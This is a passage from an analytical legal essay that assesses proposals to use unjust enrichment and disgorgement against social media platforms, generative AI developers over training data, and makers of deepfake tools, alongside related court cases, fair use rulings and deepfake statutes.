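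They expect platforms to respond by changing what their algorithms optimize for, rebuilding integrity teams and doing more against disinformation. Facebook has shown that it can make such changes. After the 2020 election, it temporarily favored news sources it rated as reliable. It also limited the number of people a user could invite to a group to 100 a day, and later to 30. They also want platforms to hire moderators who speak their users' languages. Facebook officially supported 111 languages but had staff fluent in only about 50. Whether the threat of disgorgement would lead companies to make these changes depends on how often plaintiffs win.

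### Objections

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan do not discuss it in the 2024 article, but they address it on Lawfare, where they write that they want to hold platforms responsible only for promoting content to particularly vulnerable audiences, not for the content itself. They note that the Supreme Court had just decided a case without ruling on whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

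Lower courts have since reached different conclusions. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok for recommending the blackout challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died, reasoning that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. In 2025 another appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The paper's reply works fairly well for discriminatory ads, where the wrong is in who sees the ad. It works less well for disinformation, because promoting a post is harmful only if the post itself is harmful.

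There is also a good policy argument against broad immunity. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo dispute the economic reasoning behind it, including the assumption that market incentives are enough to make platforms police bad actors. But courts have to apply Section 230 even if that reasoning is wrong.

If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, a claim based on it can avoid Section 230, but the First Amendment may protect it. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided three months after the article came out, the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, which may be closer to MSI.

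Taking only the profits does not avoid the free-speech objection. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that took criminals' income from books about their crimes, because it burdened speech based on its content. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan do not answer this objection in either article. It is weakest in the case of discriminatory job ads, since the Court held in 1973 that a newspaper had no right to sort its help-wanted ads into columns for men and women.

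The gain must also come at the plaintiff's expense. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that this does not require a loss, and that any user will probably qualify because the platform profits by misusing users' data. Some case law supports them. In 2020 a federal appeals court let users sue Facebook for tracking them while they were logged out, and held that California law lets people claim unjust profits without a matching loss. But that case concerned the collection of users' own data. Applied to harmful ranking, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's theory would give an adult who enjoyed the feed much the same claim as a child it harmed.

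A further objection is that nobody can trace profit to one algorithm, but doing so is easy for some ads. *Wired* calculated that Meta earned at least $30.3 million between 2018 and 2022 from ads placed by networks of fake accounts that it later removed. YouTube can also identify the ads it showed before extremist videos.

For ranking, a court would have to estimate what the platform would have earned with a different feed. The authors admit that this is harder, but compare it to the estimates of lost earnings that courts make in injury cases. Platforms may have better evidence than most defendants because they routinely test different feeds on different groups of users. If a test showed revenue of $100 million with one ranking and $90 million with another, the gain would be $10 million. Courts also tend to resolve remaining doubts against the wrongdoer. Still, damages are difficult to measure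 because of the same kind of problem, estimating what would have happened otherwise, so measuring gains instead helps less here than the authors suggest.

### Court cases on harm to minors

Plaintiffs have recently had considerable success against platforms, mostly by other legal routes. According to KQED, they argued that the products' design was harmful, which got around the companies' defense that they are not responsible for content. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for negligent design in the case of a young woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. Half of the award was punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to AP (2026).

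The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating consumer protection law, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. In August, a judge added $567 million to address harms to young people. Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) links the $567 million to a finding of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community as a whole.

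The largest case ended in a settlement. In August, four states went to trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland, seeking penalties that could in theory have reached $1.4 trillion, according to AP (2026). About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the company also agreed to daily time limits for children, a ban on push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts.

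Meta denied liability, and the deal still needed approval from the judge, who was inclined to grant it. According to the Daily Journal, Meta would pay $1.2 billion a year for ten years, plus up to $500 million a year if other major platforms adopt similar changes. So about $5 billion of the $17 billion depends on whether they do. The guaranteed $1.2 billion a year is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

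It is unclear whether unjust enrichment played any part in these cases. The two jury verdicts rested on negligence and consumer protection law, so plaintiffs can win large sums without claiming unjust enrichment. But neither the verdicts nor the settlement shows what Meta earned from the features the plaintiffs called harmful, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those features were still profitable after the payments.

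## Applying the same doctrine to AI training and deepfakes, 2025 and 2026

In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (2025), Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose that AI developers keep their profits but pay a fair price for the human work their models were trained on. This is less than they had asked of social networks. Later that year, in *Unreal and Unjust*, Gordon-Tapiero returned to disgorgement and applied it to companies whose tools make deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video, made or altered with AI, that show something that did not happen.

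### Human work and the limits of copyright

Developers train generative models on enormous collections of text, images and sound, mostly scraped from the internet, with sources including Wikipedia, news sites, blogs, social networks and books. Establishing who owns each item is almost impossible, and a developer may use some works several times and others not at all. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan write that OpenAI has admitted valuing New York Times articles above lower-quality sources, but their source is the newspaper's own complaint against OpenAI.

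In their view, US copyright law gives courts a choice between two bad outcomes. If training infringes copyright, owners can seek injunctions and statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of loss. These damages normally range from $750 per work to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so a developer that used 500,000 eligible books could owe from $375 million to $75 billion. They fear these remedies would end generative AI. If training is fair use, a defense that allows some unlicensed copying, creators get nothing.

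Courts deciding fair use consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market. The main precedent is the Google Books case. Google copied tens of millions of books without permission to build a search index that showed short excerpts, and an appeals court held that this was fair. Most of the scholars cited in the paper think that AI training also serves a new purpose. The effect on the market is a harder question for AI developers because their models, unlike a search index, can generate books that compete with the originals.

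The authors think a fair use ruling would eventually hurt developers too. Writers who can't earn a living would write less, and models trained increasingly on the output of other models could deteriorate (model collapse). This risk is probably smaller than they suggest. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original human data instead of replacing it. But creators can have a fair claim to payment even if models would do well without their future work.

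### Whether creators gave their work away

The authors leave dataset building and model outputs to copyright law, because building a dataset involves copying works and an output may resemble one of them. They argue that training neither copies a work nor produces a new version of one. They compare the trained model to a new author and conclude that unjust enrichment can govern training.

A gain is rightful if the recipient paid for it or the giver waived payment. The authors' example of a waiver is a homeowner who installs security cameras that also make the neighbors safer. The neighbors owe nothing because the homeowner knew they would benefit and went ahead without asking them for money. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger has no chance to agree on a fee, so courts don't infer that the doctor waived payment.

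Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think creators are more like the doctor. Third parties put some works online. Creators who published online themselves did not agree to every commercial use, especially not one that might put them out of work. Many works are also older than the technology, so their creators could not have waived payment for a use nobody had imagined.

The argument based on older works is the strongest, but it does not cover new ones. Anyone who has posted on an open website since ChatGPT's release could have known that developers might scrape it, and is in much the same position as the homeowner. A court might expect such people to have used a paywall or opted out of crawling.

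### Who would receive payment, and how much

Under the doctrine, the doctor can claim payment but a passerby who gives first aid cannot, because courts presume that the passerby volunteered. By analogy, novelists and reporters could claim payment, while people sharing their thoughts on personal blogs usually could not, and Wikipedia's volunteers would receive nothing. This distinction would reduce the number of claims, but it has little to do with how useful a work is for training.

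Claimants would not have to prove that their work improved a model, just as the doctor earns a fee even if the patient dies, because the benefit is the treatment and not the result. This reasoning covers a novel that a developer used to little effect, but not one that was never in the dataset, because the developer then received nothing comparable to treatment. The paper nearly allows even that claim, since it requires only that creators made their work available and that developers wanted such work. That requirement also fits poorly with the paper's earlier point that creators never offered their work to developers.

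The court would set the price the two sides would have agreed on if they could have bargained. In 1972, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called this kind of protection a liability rule. Others may use an owner's property without consent, but they must pay what a court decides. Under a property rule, which the authors associate with copyright, the owner can refuse. Liability rules work better when bargaining is too expensive, and no developer could negotiate with millions of authors.

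The price must also leave developers able to continue, since otherwise they would not have agreed to it. This gives a court an upper limit, and actual licenses could help it find a figure. In 2024 HarperCollins arranged a three-year AI training license at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion. The paper reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while MosaicML spent about $450,000 on a model of roughly GPT-3 quality. Only the richest developers could pay billions for data. A court could tie the payment to revenue, but then it would be awarding a share of the profits rather than the market price of the work.

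The authors expect developers to pass on some of the cost by charging users more and paying dataset companies less. They also argue that their rule would not put American firms at a disadvantage, because courts abroad usually enforce private judgments, whereas copyright is territorial. This argument seems optimistic, since an American court would first need jurisdiction over the foreign developer, and a foreign court could still refuse to enforce the judgment.

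### Preemption and the fair use rulings

The biggest legal obstacle is preemption, because the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims, and unjust enrichment is a state-law claim. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that training involves none of the rights in the Act, and that a claim for payment for labor has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

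They rely on *ML Genius v. Google*, in which the lyrics website Genius accused Google of taking its transcriptions. An appeals court found the claims preempted in 2022, but they think the decision showed future plaintiffs how to phrase better ones. That reading is generous, because the court said Genius's own complaint contradicted its claim to be protecting its labor. *Briarpatch v. Phoenix Pictures*, which they cite for the extra-element test, helps them even less, because the court held that an unjust enrichment claim was preempted.

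The claim that training copies nothing is also doubtful. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that developers copy works when they load a dataset for training, and again, temporarily, when they feed it to the model in batches. If so, the creators' complaint is about copying. Otherwise, the developer may have used only facts, ideas and patterns. Copyright law deliberately leaves these free to use, and courts have often refused to let states restrict them.

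Courts have mostly rejected such claims against AI developers. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI’s unauthorised use of protected data*, point to preemption rulings in *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by authors, and *Doe v. GitHub*, brought by programmers. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge instead dismissed the authors' claim in 2024 because they had not alleged that OpenAI obtained its benefit through fraud, mistake, coercion or request. David Millette sued OpenAI for unjust enrichment without claiming copyright infringement, arguing that no other remedy was adequate.

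Two fair use rulings from June 2025 also affect the proposal. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of market harm. But he thought training without permission would often be illegal, since models can flood the market with competing works, and he called it ridiculous to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology.

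Earlier that year, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defense for a legal research tool that competed with Thomson Reuters, though the tool did not use generative AI.

These cases make copyright look less all-or-nothing than Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan describe it. Anthropic paid a large sum and stayed in business, but it paid for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy one copy of each book, train on it and owe the author nothing more. Unjust enrichment would make the most difference in that situation, but a court is also most likely to let the developer keep the gain there.

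### How Li and Lee differ

Li and Lee cite the article on AI training and share its main aim of getting money to the people behind the data without declaring training unlawful. They would also apply the doctrine to personal data and to people's voices and faces. They use a framework from English law with four questions: whether the developer gained, whether the gain came at the owner's expense, whether it was unjust, and whether the developer has a defense. A lack of consent can make the gain unjust.

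Li and Lee disagree about fair use with Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, who would still charge for training even if building the dataset and generating outputs were both fair use. Li and Lee expect fair use to be a strong defense to unjust enrichment as well as infringement. They seem to be right, at least for US law, because a state charge on a use that Congress left free risks federal preemption. They also write that judges in the pending AI cases had not yet indicated their views on fair use, but this was out of date when the article appeared in January 2026. Lucchi, Dornis and Sierek (2026) mention *Kadrey* as a case in which a court had considered the question.

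Li and Lee's remedy would let owners recover profits larger than their losses, while Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan limit owners to a fair price because they do not regard training as a wrong. The fair price is easier to reconcile with the claim that developers need not have done anything wrong. But Li and Lee take measurement more seriously, and think that working out what one dataset contributed to a model will require new methods from both lawyers and computer scientists.

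Their comparison of countries suggests the doctrine may have better prospects outside the United States. English law, for example, allows an unjust enrichment claim alongside a copyright claim. American courts disagree on whether unjust enrichment is an independent claim.

State statutes can also displace the doctrine. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors sued a company that had allegedly cloned their voices with AI. In July 2025 a judge in New York dismissed their unjust enrichment claim because the state already had a statute on the commercial use of a person's identity. The judge only allowed the part of the case under that statute to continue, although Li and Lee write that the actors won under it.

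### Profits from deepfake tools

*Unreal and Unjust* appeared in 2025 in *Tort Liability for Deepfakes*, a special issue of the *Journal of Tort Law*. Gordon-Tapiero deals mainly with sexual deepfakes, political disinformation and fraud. Her examples include a fake Joe Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats by phone not to vote in a primary, a fake Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian troops to surrender, and a fraudster who imitated an executive's voice to get a British company to transfer $243,000. She also mentions harmless uses, such as bringing historical figures to life in a classroom.

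Victims often cannot find the person who made a deepfake, and Section 230 largely protects the platforms that spread it. In a tort case, the victim may have to show how much of the harm the creator, the people who shared the deepfake, the platform and the tool's developer each caused. Humiliation is hard to value, and the harm from political deepfakes is spread across many people, as it is with ranking algorithms. Some victims avoid suing because a case would draw more attention to the images.

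Gordon-Tapiero would therefore take profits from the companies that develop and offer the tools, rather than from the creator or the platform. She says these companies gain through higher valuations, money saved on safety, data from users' prompts and subscription fees. Sometimes the link between subscriptions and the danger is unusually direct. The video editor Kapwing, for example, lets paying users remove watermarks, which can show viewers that AI made a video.

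Valuations are much less useful, because they reflect everything a company does. She also wrongly values Google's DeepMind at $67.05 billion. Her footnote leads to the stock page of DeepMind Platform, an unrelated company listed in South Korea. Gordon-Tapiero's *Corrigendum* (2026), in the journal's March issue, corrected only the European grant number.

A court would do better to ask what a company gained by leaving out a safeguard. Suppose an image generator earns $100 million a year, and proper safeguards would cost $2 million and drive away customers worth $5 million in profit. The company gains $7 million by leaving them out, and a court could take that amount while leaving the company what it earns from harmless pictures.

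The article's discussion of remedies is less careful than the one in the AI training article. Gordon-Tapiero says that a gain can be unjust even if the recipient did nothing wrong, but then asks for disgorgement, which courts mostly reserve for wrongdoers. Her better argument is that companies made dangerous design choices, but that makes the claim depend on fault and brings back some of the difficulties of tort law.

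Deepfakes often earn no money for anyone. A student might use a free app to make a fake nude of a classmate and send it to friends. Under the proposal, the classmate could sue the app's developer, which may have gained from the prompts and from spending less on safety, even though this image brought in nothing. But if 10,000 victims shared the $7 million in the invented example, each would receive $700, and the image might still be online. If the developer had released the model for free and collected no prompts, there might be almost no gain to recover.

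Gordon-Tapiero accepts that ordinary damages claims will sometimes suit victims better. As with platforms, she would also let public plaintiffs sue and have courts send some of the money to good causes, in this case groups that support survivors of sexual assault or teach digital literacy. These measures would deter companies more than they would compensate individual victims.

### Deepfake laws and product liability

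The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 gives some victims more direct help. It makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove these deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not let victims sue for money.

California's law on sexual deepfakes lets victims recover both the defendant's monetary gain and damages. A victim can choose statutory damages, which helps when nobody made a profit. A 2025 amendment extended liability to those who knowingly facilitate such deepfakes. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, also lists a California law that prevents AI developers and users from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. For sexual deepfakes, California already has part of what Gordon-Tapiero wants, without the uncertainty of a general doctrine. As *Lovo* shows, such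 statutes may also make courts less willing to apply the doctrine.

Political deepfakes are harder to regulate. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down one California law on election deepfakes under the First Amendment and blocked another because of Section 230. A claim for profits from political deepfakes would probably raise similar free-speech objections, especially if the deepfakes were satire.

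Kadri and West (2025), in *Deepfake Torts*, find that legislators are adapting tort rules on matters such as causation and remedies to deepfakes. Kadri and West consider liability for companies that enable deepfakes as one way to fill the remaining gaps.

In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) develop that idea, arguing that companies developing generative AI are manufacturers of unsafe tools and that courts should hold them responsible under common law. This could supply the legal wrong that the argument in *Unreal and Unjust* needs. If a court found a tool defective because it lacked a reasonable safeguard, it would have a better reason to take the profit the company made by leaving the safeguard out.

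Gordon-Tapiero's article on AI companions also relies on product liability, and she wants courts to develop standards for defective software case by case. She is particularly concerned about vulnerable users, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) reports her warning that chatbots can worsen anxiety and depression. It also describes Wheeler's proposal that the US Food and Drug Administration regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices. An agency could require evidence of safety before a product is released, whereas courts usually act after someone has been harmed. But many companion apps do not claim to provide therapy, so product liability could reach companies that a rule for medical devices would miss.
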